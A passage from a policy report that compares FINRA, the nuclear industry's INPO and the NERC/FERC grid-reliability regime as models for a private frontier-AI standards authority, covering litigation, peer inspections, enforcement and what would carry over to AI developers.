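FINRA then began an expedited proceeding against Alpine in April 2023, while the appeal was pending. It accused the firm of violating the order to stop on more than 35,000 occasions by charging over $4 million in unreasonable fees and commissions, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*. Alpine could not appeal to the council under this procedure. It could ask the SEC for a review, but any expulsion would take effect in the meantime unless the SEC decided otherwise. A district court refused to stop the proceeding, but in July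 2023 an appeals court blocked it while considering the case.

On 22 November 2024, the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit ruled that FINRA could not expel Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the firm had missed its chance to ask for a review. All three judges agreed on this, according to Sidley's *D.C. Circuit Enjoins FINRA from Expelling Member Before SEC Review* (2024). They split two to one on FINRA's wider authority, and the majority let the expedited case continue.

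The court relied on the private non-delegation doctrine, which limits Congress's ability to give government power to private parties. The best-known case is *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers help set wages and hours for their competitors. Private bodies may help regulate an industry, but a government agency must have the final say. The SEC normally has the final say over FINRA's decisions. But a brokerage quickly loses its customers if it cannot trade, so Alpine might have gone out of business before the SEC could review FINRA's decision. The court was ruling on a temporary injunction, so it held only that Alpine would probably win on this point.

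In March 2025 the National Adjudicatory Council finally decided the original appeal. It upheld Alpine's expulsion but suspended it pending SEC review, InvestmentNews' *Finra moves to boot Alpine Securities* (2025) reported. The council also reduced the repayment to customers to $802,678, according to Shumaker's *FINRA Issues Administrative Order and Decision Regarding Alpine Sanctions*. That cut of about two-thirds suggests that FINRA's internal appeals can change the outcome, even though Alpine lost on the main point.

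On 2 June 2025 the Supreme Court refused to hear Alpine's request to stop FINRA's proceedings. The same day, FINRA filed a rule change that delays expulsions until the SEC has finished its review. According to the Federal Register notice (2025), the change also covers cancelled memberships and some refusals to let a disqualified firm remain a member. It does not apply to firms that ignore the charges or skip FINRA's own appeals, or to individuals, so a barred broker still has to stop work while the SEC considers the case.

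Alpine had asked the SEC to review its expulsion in April 2025. It obtained several extensions, and a 43-day government shutdown caused further delay. The SEC's *Order Granting Third Motion for Extension of Time* (2025) set 13 January 2026 as the deadline for the last brief. In June 2026, the SEC's *Administrative Proceeding File No. 3-22471* listed only scheduling orders, with no decision. Nearly seven years after the complaint, the expulsion had still not taken effect.

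Such delays would be a serious problem for frontier AI, where a model may be out of date within months. But a court might accept a temporary hold on a model that took effect before an agency's review. The appeals court treated expulsion as special because it could destroy a firm before anybody reviewed the decision, whereas a developer that had to delay one model could usually keep selling its older ones.

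### The remaining constitutional challenges

On 23 April 2026 Judge Beryl Howell dismissed the rest of Alpine's lawsuit. She ruled for FINRA on seven of the eight claims and found that she had no jurisdiction over the eighth, which concerned jury trials. That claim would have to go directly to an appeals court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026). Alpine said it would appeal.

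Alpine had argued that FINRA does the government's work and that its officers should therefore answer to the president. Howell replied that this argument "starts with wishful thinking", according to Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*. In her view, FINRA is a private organisation whose rules and decisions the SEC can change. She noted that the industry had set up the NASD "without any government intervention", which overstates the industry's independence, because the NASD was created to take up an offer in the Maloney Act. But her main point is strong, because the SEC has extensive control over FINRA and the new rule on expulsions increases it. The Supreme Court had also upheld a private company's role in a telephone subsidy scheme in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), because the company advised the government agency that made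 the decisions.

Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss the SEC's commissioners, but he cannot directly dismiss the people who run FINRA. That is an advantage of the model for anyone worried about political control of an AI regulator, although a president could still pressure FINRA through the SEC.

Dochtor Kennedy, a lawyer for brokers in similar cases, told Financial Planning that the SEC's review is "symbolic at best", because it relies on a record that FINRA's procedures produced. Ordinary courts give defendants more ways to gather and present evidence. The criticism is fair, and it would apply more strongly to AI if the private body had run all the tests and the agency lacked the expertise or computing power to repeat them.

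The right to a jury may be the greater threat to FINRA. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the SEC must go before a jury when it seeks fines for securities fraud. In June 2026 another federal appeals court rejected a claim by Eric Smith, a brokerage owner who had never registered with FINRA, that FINRA had no authority over him. But the court also raised doubts about cases decided without a jury, according to InvestmentNews' *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts* (2026). If courts extended *Jarkesy* to FINRA, its panels might lose the power to impose some fines. An AI body with statutory powers to fine companies could face the same challenge, and might have to defend its technical judgements before a jury.

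In March 2026, a district judge in North Carolina dismissed a third case, brought by the broker Frank Black, after finding that the court no longer had jurisdiction. The dismissal therefore did not settle whether FINRA is constitutional. Bloomberg Law's *SEC, Finra Sidestep Broker Challenge as Judge Defers to 4th Cir* (2026) reported that Black has to pursue his claims before an appeals court. Pacific Legal Foundation, which represents Black, presents the decision as support for him in *Court agrees FINRA is unconstitutional but dismisses case on timing* (2026).

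### What a private AI body would lack

A broker that lost its FINRA membership would lose its whole business, so that threat can outweigh almost any gain from breaking the rules. But no law would require AI developers to join the Standards Authority, so one that left or was expelled could go on selling its models.

NASD membership was voluntary for over forty years, but the NASD always relied on a statute, the Maloney Act, which allowed its members to refuse discounts to outsiders. The closest equivalent for AI might be an agreement among the Authority's members to offer computing power on better terms to certified developers. Congress would similarly need to protect that agreement from antitrust suits.

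No agency would have to approve the Authority's rules either. The founders might welcome that, because they could update their tests quickly and keep politicians out. But a small developer that thought a test favoured Google's models could only complain to the Authority or go to court. If Congress ordered every developer to obey the Authority, the law would be open to challenge under *Carter Coal* unless an agency had the final say, because it would let leading companies bind their competitors. That agency would need enough experts to disagree with the Authority when necessary. CAISI is the obvious candidate, though it would probably need more resources.

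Even with a statute, expulsion might be too drastic to use. When FINRA expels one of its 3,200 brokers, the customers can take their accounts elsewhere. Expelling one of a handful of frontier developers would disrupt millions of users and many businesses, and would leave its competitors with more market power. The developer might therefore doubt that anyone would carry out the threat.

A power to hold back a single model would be easier to use. Congress could let the Authority delay a release for a few weeks while a federal agency reviewed the test results and decided whether to extend the delay. FINRA can similarly seek temporary orders against brokers before finishing the full case. Without a statute, the Authority could write the same delay into its membership contract, but a developer in a close race could resign and release the model the same day.

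## INPO: nuclear operators inspecting each other

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is a private body that inspects American nuclear plants. No law requires utilities to join, but all those that run nuclear plants belong. INPO cannot fine a utility or close a reactor, so it resembles the planned Standards Authority more closely than FINRA does. However, a utility that ignores INPO risks losing its insurance and eventually its licence, because its insurer and its federal regulator both consider INPO's findings.

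### Three Mile Island and shared fate

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from a reactor. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Little radiation escaped and nobody died. A similar valve had stuck at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio eighteen months earlier. Staff there noticed in time, but the lesson never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

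A presidential inquiry called for stricter federal rules and said the industry must also "set and police its own standards of excellence". The utilities founded INPO two months later, in December 1979.

The utilities moved quickly because the accident had hurt all of them. *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* (Wallace, 2011) counts 100 planned plants cancelled afterwards and 32 years without a new licence. Rising costs and slower growth in demand had already led utilities to cancel orders, so the accident was not the only cause. But executives now believed that another accident anywhere could close all their plants. Walter McCarthy, the head of Detroit Edison, told his fellow chief executives that "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee." *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) takes the remark from Joseph Rees's *Hostages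 of Each Other*, the main study of INPO.

A utility can gain by neglecting safety even when an accident at any utility would hurt them all. Suppose there are fifty utilities, and an accident at any of them would cost each one $2 billion. Cutting maintenance saves one utility $10 million but raises the chance of an accident by 0.2 percentage points. Its own expected loss rises by only $4 million, so it still comes out ahead. But the other 49 utilities' expected losses rise by a total of $196 million, which gives them a good reason to pay for inspectors.

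### How INPO evaluates a plant

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, which considered INPO as a model for the oil industry, reported that INPO then evaluated each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and a third were employees of other utilities who joined for that one inspection.

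The team spends two weeks studying data from the plant and two weeks on site, where it watches people at work and operators in a simulator. It then takes about a week to write its report and perhaps another to review it with INPO's president.

INPO discourages its inspectors from simply working through a checklist. One inspector's notes from 1985 begin with a broad objective, that managers should monitor and improve the work at their plant. The inspector found that managers were not involved enough in daily work, and cited problems in maintenance and housekeeping. The inspector recommended that managers observe the work more often, which would be hard for a utility to satisfy by writing a new policy.

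The team presents its findings to the utility's chief executive, and INPO grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. The utility replies with a plan for fixing the problems. INPO passes useful lessons on to other plants without naming the one it inspected.

In 2010 INPO had about 400 staff and a budget of $99 million, to which each utility contributed according to its number of reactors. It matched the industry's salaries, which government agencies often cannot afford to do, so it could hire people who knew as much about reactors as those they inspected.

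### Why utilities care about their grades

INPO's president gathers the chief executives in a private room once a year and shows them every site's grade. In 2010, about 40% of sites had a 1, between 40% and 50% had a 2, and most of the rest had a 3 or 4. The head of a utility with a 4 had to explain it at the meeting. One chief executive told Rees that seeing the rankings "kind of hits you right between the eyeballs", and called the method "management by embarrassment".

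Embarrassing an executive in front of his peers works better than embarrassing him in a newspaper would. The other executives run reactors themselves, so he cannot easily dismiss their opinion as ignorant. They also have money at stake, and they can offer to lend him staff.

Plants with good grades also pay less for insurance from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by the utilities. NEIL covers damage to their plants, decontamination and interruptions in power production. A utility that left INPO would have to show NEIL that it had equally good oversight from somewhere else, and by 2010 none had tried. Federal rules require reactor owners to carry insurance for cleaning up after an accident, so a utility that lost NEIL's cover could have trouble keeping its licence.

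The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, can order a plant to shut down. INPO meets with the NRC four times a year and notifies it of serious problems at particular plants. The NRC also relies on INPO to oversee much of the industry's training. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, considers INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

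### Warnings and a shutdown at Peach Bottom

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania is the best-known test of INPO's influence. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out the history in a confidential letter to a board committee at Philadelphia Electric, the plant's operator. Austin (1988) forwarded the letter to the NRC on the company's behalf.

INPO first found clear evidence of declining performance in December 1984. It returned a year later, ahead of schedule, and gave the plant a 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low", and met him privately in April 1986 after operators had mishandled the control rods, which regulate the nuclear reaction. That June the NRC fined the company $200,000 for repeated errors and warned of complacency among the operators, according to an NRC document. By the autumn INPO saw some improvement and raised the grade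 to 4.

In late 1986 the company hired six engineers from General Electric to make the operators more professional. The engineers complained to managers about the operators' conduct, without result, and then went to the NRC. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered both reactors to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty. The oil spill commission wrote that INPO's concerns prompted the order, but Pate himself credited the engineers. *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (Stello, 1988) likewise traced the order to information the NRC received in March 1987.

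INPO had more success after the shutdown. At the company's request, it set up a five-person industry panel to advise on the recovery. The company's plan, submitted in August, mainly blamed the operators. Pate told the board committee that the plan might well satisfy the NRC, but improvements would not last because the company's approach to management had not changed. In September INPO gave the plant another rating of 5. When its team presented further problems in October, the chief executive asked, in effect, whether they realised he had just reorganised.

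In December the company refused to show INPO the records of its internal investigation, seven inches of interview notes, but gave way when Pate insisted. Witnesses described rubber-band fights, video games and a time when everybody in the control room was asleep. In his January letter Pate called the situation "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He pointed out that operators and plant managers had lost their jobs while nobody at headquarters had, and he asked the company to send copies to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes INPO as leaking damaging information to the NRC, but Pate made this request openly.

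The board then pushed the top managers into what Taylor and Wolak call "early retirement", and their successors carried out INPO's reforms. The NRC fined the company $1.25 million, the largest fine the agency had imposed until then, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989). The first reactor restarted in May 1989 and the second that December, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers*. More than two years without electricity to sell must have cost the company far more than the fine.

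INPO correctly identified weak management more than two years before the shutdown, but its grades and private meetings did not persuade the company to fix it. The oil spill commission wrote that a grade of 5 triggers a shutdown, yet the NRC closed Peach Bottom about fifteen months after the plant first received one. The company's board replaced the managers only when its reactors were idle and it needed the NRC's permission to restart them. Still, the NRC might have allowed a restart under the old managers if INPO had not kept criticising them.

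### Safer plants and uncertain causes

American reactors have become much more reliable since 1979. A common measure is the capacity factor, the electricity a plant produces in a year as a share of what it would produce if it always ran at full power. According to Taylor and Wolak, the national average rose from less than 50% in the early 1970s to almost 91% in 2010.

The NRC counted about 530 unplanned shutdowns in 1985 and reported that the number had fallen nearly tenfold by 2007. Workers' radiation exposure fell to about a sixth of its 1985 level. *Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) explains that unplanned shutdowns matter for safety because most begin with an emergency stop, which puts extreme stress on equipment.

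It is harder to show that the risk of a catastrophe fell. Wallace counts 400 reactor-years of operation in the United States before Three Mile Island, without a major accident. At a rate of one accident per 400 reactor-years, the country's roughly one hundred reactors would have had one about every four years since then. They have had none on that scale, but a single accident is far too few to estimate a rate from. There has also been at least one near miss. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse discovered damage that neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed. Leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of a reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining.

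INPO's share of the improvement is unknown, mainly because the NRC tightened its own rules on training, control rooms and emergencies at the same time. Every nuclear utility joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare with members. David and colleagues found that the risk of unplanned outages fell after the accident and linked this to efforts led by the NRC. Taylor and Wolak studied much the same history and gave more of the credit to INPO.

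Changes in ownership complicate the later figures. From the late 1990s, utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that sell electricity at market prices and lose money whenever a reactor stops. The number of reactor operators fell from 45 in 1995 to 25 by 2012. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2011) associates these changes with a 10% rise in operating efficiency. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) found that safety improved after the sales. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* corrected problems in the data on emergency shutdowns and found a much smaller effect, which was not statistically significant before 2008.

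The sales came too late to explain the progress of the 1980s, but some states had already begun to reward utilities for running their reactors more. From 1988, for example, California paid the owner of the Diablo Canyon plant a fixed price for its electricity, well above the plant's running costs. Rees's interviews give good reason to believe that INPO changed how executives behaved, but they cannot show how many shutdowns it prevented.

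### Candour and public accountability

INPO originally sent its reports to the whole industry, hoping to shame the worst performers. Rees read dozens of them and concluded that the inspectors were "pulling their punches" because the chief executives worried about the possible consequences of such reports. INPO then restricted each report to the plant's owner. James Ellis, its head in 2010, said that this made discussions more candid. That is plausible, since an operator may be willing to admit a mistake to a colleague from another plant but not in a document that a lawyer could use in court.

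The drawback of this confidentiality is that people who live near a plant do not know its grade. In 1986 the neighbours of Peach Bottom could learn that the NRC had fined its owner, but not that INPO had put the plant in its lowest category. Pate marked his letter private and confidential, and the press did not report its criticism until early 1988, when the reactors had been shut for most of a year. The Union of Concerned Scientists has accused INPO of not inspecting some plants rigorously enough, and has asked whether it can be impartial when the industry pays for it. Outsiders cannot judge either criticism without seeing INPO's reports.

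Shared fate can also give companies a reason to hide problems. After the accident, the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, and the case began to reveal embarrassing facts about both. According to Trout, other nuclear utilities pressed the two companies to settle.

In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold reports that INPO had given it voluntarily. Frontier developers also give CAISI their models voluntarily, so the government could use a similar argument to keep the test results secret.

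INPO's secrecy is easier to accept because the NRC publishes its own inspection reports. But Camacho reports that the NRC plans to inspect plants less, and that Nieh has defended this by citing the industry's strong safety culture. The public would then depend more on INPO's inspections, whose results it cannot see. Frontier AI has no regular public inspection reports, so a confidential body modelled on INPO would leave the public with little except what the companies chose to disclose.

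### What would carry over to AI developers

Several researchers think AI developers could learn from the nuclear industry. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws on nuclear power and aviation to argue that voluntary industry bodies can make good use of companies' expertise. One of RAND's models for AI security is an industry consortium that certifies companies. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that the literature on domestic safety rules is fairly optimistic about borrowing from nuclear regulation.

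Trout makes the most detailed comparison with INPO. He argues that frontier developers share a reputation that an "AI Three Mile Island" could destroy, and that they need a way to police each other. He thinks the Frontier Model Forum has "a very long way to go" before it resembles INPO. Trout works for AIUC, the start-up that insures companies using AI agents, but it did not fund his research.

The argument from shared fate is weaker for AI. Taylor and Wolak note that a government can close every reactor because other fuels can replace nuclear power, but it cannot do without its banks. They think this helps explain why banks did not police each other before the 2008 crisis. AI is becoming more like banking as businesses and governments come to depend on it. Governments also seem likely to act against one developer at a time. When the Commerce Department forced Fable 5 off the market in 2026,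 competing models stayed on sale. A disaster that killed many people might provoke a wider ban, but an American ban would not stop foreign developers or remove open models that people had already downloaded.

Competition also makes peer inspection harder. In 1979 most utilities had a regional monopoly, so they lost nothing by teaching each other to run a reactor. An OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inspecting Google DeepMind would see unreleased models and valuable training methods. INPO survived when electricity markets became competitive, so competition does not necessarily rule out peer inspection, but its members all sell the same electricity and gain little from secret methods. An AI version would probably have to rely on permanent staff, and would lose some of the practical knowledge that current employees of AI companies bring. A private annual meeting at which rival chief executives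 discussed each other's failings would also need careful antitrust advice.

A five-week INPO-style evaluation every two years would miss most new models, but it could still examine how a company is run. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's executives reportedly called for faster testing despite staff concerns about security. Experienced inspectors might well have discovered this by interviewing staff, much as INPO found that managers at Peach Bottom ignored problems.

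Frontier developers have no equivalent of NEIL. Trout wants the government to make them insure against catastrophes, preferably through a mutual insurer they own. Each developer would then help pay for the others' disasters, which would give it a reason to inspect the other developers. He estimates that commercial insurers can cover at most about $20 billion. A loss of that size would cost five equal members $4 billion each. But NEIL mainly covers damage to the utilities' own plants, while an AI catastrophe would mostly hurt other people. Developers would have little to insure unless the law made them liable for that harm.

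The nuclear industry's history also suggests that insurance is not enough. Utilities had liability insurance before Three Mile Island, and since 1975 the law had required them to share the cost of each other's worst accidents. As Trout acknowledges, they set up an effective body to police each other only after Three Mile Island.

American AI developers also have no regulator like the NRC, which licenses every reactor and can suspend a licence under published rules. They face government pressure, and ARI (2026) claims that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases, but on unspecified criteria. INPO can warn a utility to fix a problem before the NRC notices it because it and the utility know roughly what the NRC requires. A private AI body could not give such a warning if the government kept its criteria secret. The European Commission is more like the NRC, since it can order a model's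 withdrawal under a published law.

Even in the nuclear industry, newcomers are less convinced that they need INPO. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers, though several of the others said they might join later. Most of these companies have never built a reactor, so they have no plants to lose if somebody else has an accident. An AI start-up trying to catch up with the leading developers would also have little to lose from another company's accident.

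## Electricity, boilers and offshore drilling: voluntary standards made mandatory

American utilities used peer pressure to keep the power grid reliable long before INPO applied it to nuclear plants, but for almost forty years no regulator could make a careless utility follow the grid's rules. After a huge blackout in 2003, Congress let the industry keep writing the rules but gave a federal agency the power to approve them and allowed fines for breaking them. Rules for steam boilers and offshore drilling also began as private documents and became binding when governments cited them in laws and regulations.

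### Voluntary rules for the power grid

Power lines link utilities across the United States and Canada, so a fault at one company can cut off another's customers. After a 1965 blackout in the Northeast, utilities set up the National Electric Reliability Council, now called NERC, in 1968. Its members agreed on criteria for running the grid, but nobody could punish a utility that ignored them. According to *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (First and Faugust, 2025), the system relied entirely on peer pressure and mutual self-interest. First and Faugust are lawyers at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which now oversees NERC.

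Peer pressure was easier to rely on while most utilities had regional monopolies. In the 1990s they began to compete in wholesale electricity markets, and a company that spent money on its neighbours' reliability could lose business to one that didn't. In 1997 a panel set up by NERC and a Department of Energy task force both concluded that the rules had to become mandatory. NERC redesigned itself, borrowing heavily from the securities industry's self-regulators, and by February 1999 it and a broad coalition of industry groups had agreed on the text of a proposed law. Several bills in Congress included that text, but none passed.

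### The blackout of August 2003

A power line that carries a heavy load heats up, expands and sags. If a tree underneath has grown too tall, electricity jumps from the line to the tree, and automatic switches disconnect the line. The current then shifts to other lines, which heat up and sag in turn.

On 14 August 2003 the Ohio utility FirstEnergy lost three major lines near Cleveland in this way between 3:05 and 3:41 pm. None was carrying more than its emergency limit, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). The company's alarm software had failed at 2:14 pm, and its operators did not realise this for almost an hour and a half, although other utilities phoned to ask what was wrong. An engineer at the regional coordinator, which was supposed to watch over FirstEnergy's part of the grid, had turned off an automatic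 monitoring program to fix an error and gone to lunch without turning it back on.

Soon after 4 pm the failures spread across eight states and Ontario. About 50 million people lost power, some for four days, and the blackout cost the United States between $4 billion and $10 billion. The task force concluded that FirstEnergy could have confined the blackout to northern Ohio by cutting off some customers in time.

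NERC's investigators found seven violations of its policies, four by FirstEnergy and three by regional coordinators. For example, FirstEnergy did not return its system to a safe state within 30 minutes of losing the first line and did not warn its neighbours. One policy was so vague that the investigators could not identify exactly which requirement the coordinators had broken.

The overgrown trees were not among the seven violations, because NERC had no rule about trees. FirstEnergy cleared its lines on a five-year cycle, which was normal for the industry, but a study for the task force concluded that normal practice was inadequate. Fines for breaking the existing rules would therefore not have addressed the trees. A frontier AI law that only made developers' current practices compulsory could likewise leave inadequate practices in place.

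The task force also found that a utility that failed a NERC audit did not have to fix the problem. It put much of the blame on NERC's members, who voted on the standards, decided how much auditing to support and ultimately paid for NERC's $13 million budget through their dues. Its main recommendation was to make the rules mandatory, with substantial penalties.

According to NERC, it rewrote its policies as 90 measurable standards, which took effect in April 2005 but were still voluntary. That August, Congress passed the Energy Policy Act, which used the industry's 1999 text almost word for word. When the first mandatory standards took effect in June 2007, NERC's president, Rick Sergel, told ElectricNet (2007) that voluntary guidelines had "worked very well to a point, but they were not enough."

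### How NERC and FERC divide the work

The Act lets FERC certify a single organisation to write and enforce reliability standards, and FERC chose NERC in July 2006. NERC's drafting teams consist mainly of industry experts, and a draft normally needs a two-thirds majority in a vote of utilities and other interested groups. FERC then approves the standard or sends it back. It can also order NERC to address a specific problem by a deadline, but NERC decides how. FERC therefore has less control over the wording than the SEC, which can rewrite FINRA's rules itself.

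FERC must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise, but it may not defer to NERC on how a standard would affect competition. A similar clause in an AI law would partly address the complaint that leading developers will write rules to keep competitors out, because a public agency would have to examine that risk itself.

In practice FERC influences the standards mainly through its orders. NERC submitted 107 standards for the first round. In March 2007 FERC approved 83 of them but ordered changes to 56 of those, in more than 330 separate instructions. It held back the other 24 until NERC supplied more information. According to Hydro-Québec's *Reliability News No. 4*, the approved standards took effect on 4 June, and violators could be fined from 18 June.

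In its first two decades in the role, FERC sent back only three standards, but by March 2016 it had issued 819 instructions. Approving a flawed standard and ordering improvements puts a rule in force while experts work on a better one. This approach would suit frontier AI, where waiting for a fully reliable test could mean having no test for years.

Utilities can still delay a standard by voting against it. In 2010 FERC complained that they had used the ballot to hold up a change it had ordered. NERC then gave its board powers to break such deadlocks. The board can call a technical conference and hold another vote that needs only 60% approval, or it can have a committee or NERC's managers write the standard. The board first used these powers in 2024, after utilities repeatedly rejected a draft on how wind and solar equipment should behave during faults. The conference led to a compromise,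 which passed.

Drafting has been slow. In 2007 NERC expected to write most standards within 12 months and complicated ones within 15, but by 2010 the average was 21.7 months. After three years NERC had dealt with only about 15% of FERC's instructions from the first round. Utilities complained that drafting took their best engineers away from their normal jobs. By March 2016, however, only 46 of the 819 instructions were outstanding.

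Almost two years is far too long for a test of AI models, as the slow progress of the EU's AI standards also suggests. It might be acceptable for rules that change less often, such as how quickly a developer must report an incident or what an outside auditor may see.

NERC also keeps a register of the companies its standards cover, so companies do not have to work out alone whether they are covered. The standards generally apply to lines of 100,000 volts or more, but NERC can also register any company it reasonably considers important to the grid's reliability. The register held between 1,200 and 1,400 companies for most of the period, and more than 1,800 after FERC told NERC to add more owners of wind and solar plants. Companies can appeal to NERC and then to FERC, but only about 35 appeals have been made since 2007. The small number of appeals is encouraging for an AI law that, like the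 EU's, combines a fixed threshold with a power to add unusual cases, although the number of developers near an AI threshold could change much faster.

### Tree-trimming, from no rule to fines

The task force had asked for clear, enforceable rules on the distance between trees and power lines. NERC's first tree standard became enforceable on 18 June 2007, according to *Enforcement Explained* (Reisinger, 2025). Reisinger is a lawyer at ReliabilityFirst, one of six regional bodies that enforce the standards on NERC's behalf.

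The 2007 standard mostly required each utility to write a plan and follow it. The utility decided how often to inspect its lines and how far back to cut the trees, subject to a minimum distance. California's SB 53 takes the same approach to AI developers' safety frameworks.

Violations followed within weeks. On 15 August 2007 a tree knocked out a Baltimore Gas & Electric power line. The company knew the tree was too close but had left it there because a homeowner asked it to. It reported the violation itself and paid $180,000, according to White & Case's *NERC Case Notes*. Commonwealth Edison paid $225,000 for three outages in July 2008. Alabama Power paid $50,000 after kudzu, a fast-growing vine, interfered with a line.

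The second version, which FERC approved in 2013, set common minimum requirements. According to the Federal Register's *Revisions to Reliability Standard for Transmission Vegetation Management* (2013), a utility now breaks the rule if it lets a tree grow closer to a line than the minimum distance set in the standard, even if the line never fails. It must also inspect every covered line at least once a year and complete all the work in its annual plan. The standard exempts events outside the utility's control, such as natural disasters.

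FERC approved this text but did not accept all of NERC's judgements. NERC had calculated the distances with a formula, and FERC ordered it to check them with physical tests. NERC had also rated violations on less critical lines as medium risk, and FERC told it to raise the rating to high because earlier disturbances had begun on such lines. An agency needs its own engineers to challenge an industry body on points like these, and FERC had a national laboratory check the formula.

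The current version of the standard dates from April 2024. Between January 2020 and August 2025, NERC and its regional bodies settled eight violations of earlier versions, with an average penalty of more than $200,000. Reisinger reports that more than half of the violations posed a serious risk to the grid. Some utilities had inspected their lines when the trees had no leaves, and others had left nearly all the work to contractors without supervising them properly. The standard does not cover trees that fall onto a line from outside the utility's strip of land, which cause about 28 outages a year.

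Electricity regulators took six years to move from requiring utilities to follow their own plans to setting common minimum requirements. SB 53 is still at the first stage. But regulators in 2007 could measure the distance between a tree and a wire, and there is no comparable measure of how close an AI model is to being dangerous.

### What a violation costs

Regional bodies find violations through audits, and utilities report many themselves. Most cases end in a settlement. NERC sends the penalty to FERC, and it takes effect after 30 days unless the utility or FERC asks for a review. In its *Guidance Order on Reliability Notices of Penalty* (2008), FERC told the regional bodies what evidence to include. According to First and Faugust, FERC wanted them to state how many days each violation lasted, because the maximum fine is calculated by the day. SB 53 has no such rule for counting violations.

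In 2025 the maximum fine was $1,584,648 per violation per day, so a violation lasting 30 days could cost a utility more than $47 million. Actual fines are usually far smaller, because the law requires them to bear a reasonable relation to the seriousness of the violation. One utility in the American Electric Power group let an elm grow too close to a line for about a year, until the tree caused an outage in August 2010. The line was lightly loaded and no customers lost power. The utility was fined $90,000, or less than $250 a day, when the maximum was $1 million a day.

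The fine can be much larger when customers lose power. In February 2008 an engineer at Florida Power & Light disabled some of the equipment that protects the grid from faults and did not tell the control room. A large part of Florida lost power, and the company agreed to pay $25 million.

Utilities also have less to gain from breaking the rules than AI developers do. The task force asked regulators to let utilities recover the cost of reliability work, such as tree trimming, from their customers, and a regulated utility does not lose its market by doing that work. A fine large enough to deter a utility could therefore be too small to deter an AI developer in close competition with others.

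Treating every violation alike was a mistake. At first, even a minor lapse with no fine required a thick file of agreements, plans and certificates. Companies reported more than 1,200 violations in 2008, and the backlog grew so large that in October 2009 NERC sent 564 proposed penalties to FERC in one filing. NERC now handles minor violations through a shorter process, but FERC has twice refused to let it drop important parts of public or agency oversight to save time. In 2017 FERC insisted that NERC continue to publish minor violations that companies had recorded themselves, and in 2022 it rejected proposals that would have let FERC see less of NERC's enforcement. When NERC publishes violations, it can withhold details that would endanger the grid's security.

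### Whether the grid became more reliable

No tree has set off a cascading blackout since the standards became mandatory. The worst outage caused by a tree since then, in 2007, affected about 40,000 customers and spread to only one neighbouring system. First and Faugust acknowledge that this could be due to the standards or to "sheer luck".

This could well be luck, because such blackouts were always rare. Suppose trees helped cause large blackouts in only two of the 39 years of voluntary rules, 1996 and 2003. At that rate, there would be about a 40% chance of going the next 18 years without one, even if the standards had changed nothing. Smaller incidents are better evidence because there are more of them, and FERC noted in 2013 that utilities had made important progress in keeping trees away from lines. But utilities also had better cameras and laser surveys, and the memory of the 2003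 blackout would have made them more careful even without the standards.

Large blackouts have had other causes. The 2008 blackout in Florida and the 2011 blackout in Arizona and Southern California both began with human error, and in both cases operators did not know enough about the state of the grid. About ten years after the standards became mandatory, Power Magazine's *Where Are We After 10 Years of Bulk Electric System Reliability Standards?* asked whether the benefits were worth the cost of compliance. That is also hard to answer because large blackouts are rare.

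The most serious failure concerned cold weather. After power plants froze in the Southwest in 2011, NERC began work on a standard for winter preparation. It dropped the project after one of its committees ranked extreme weather as a low priority and decided that voluntary guidelines were enough. Plants failed again in 2014 and 2018, and a survey found that a third of plant owners and operators still had no winter protection. In February 2021 freezing weather in Texas and nearby states led to the largest deliberate power cuts in American history, and hundreds of people died. NERC submitted its first cold-weather standards that June.

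FERC could have ordered a standard at any time after 2011 but left the matter to NERC. In 2023 it reviewed a later set of NERC's rules, which gave existing plants five years to install protection and let owners declare themselves exempt. FERC ordered NERC to shorten the period and tighten the exemptions. A backstop regulator can correct weak rules, but it may overlook the same danger as the industry until people have died.

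### Boilers and the engineers' code

Binding rules for steam boilers came much earlier, mainly from the states. Around 1900, a boiler exploded somewhere in the United States about once a day. On 20 March 1905, an old spare boiler blew up at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. It shot through the building, which collapsed and caught fire, and 58 people died. Investigators blamed a crack hidden where two steel plates overlapped.

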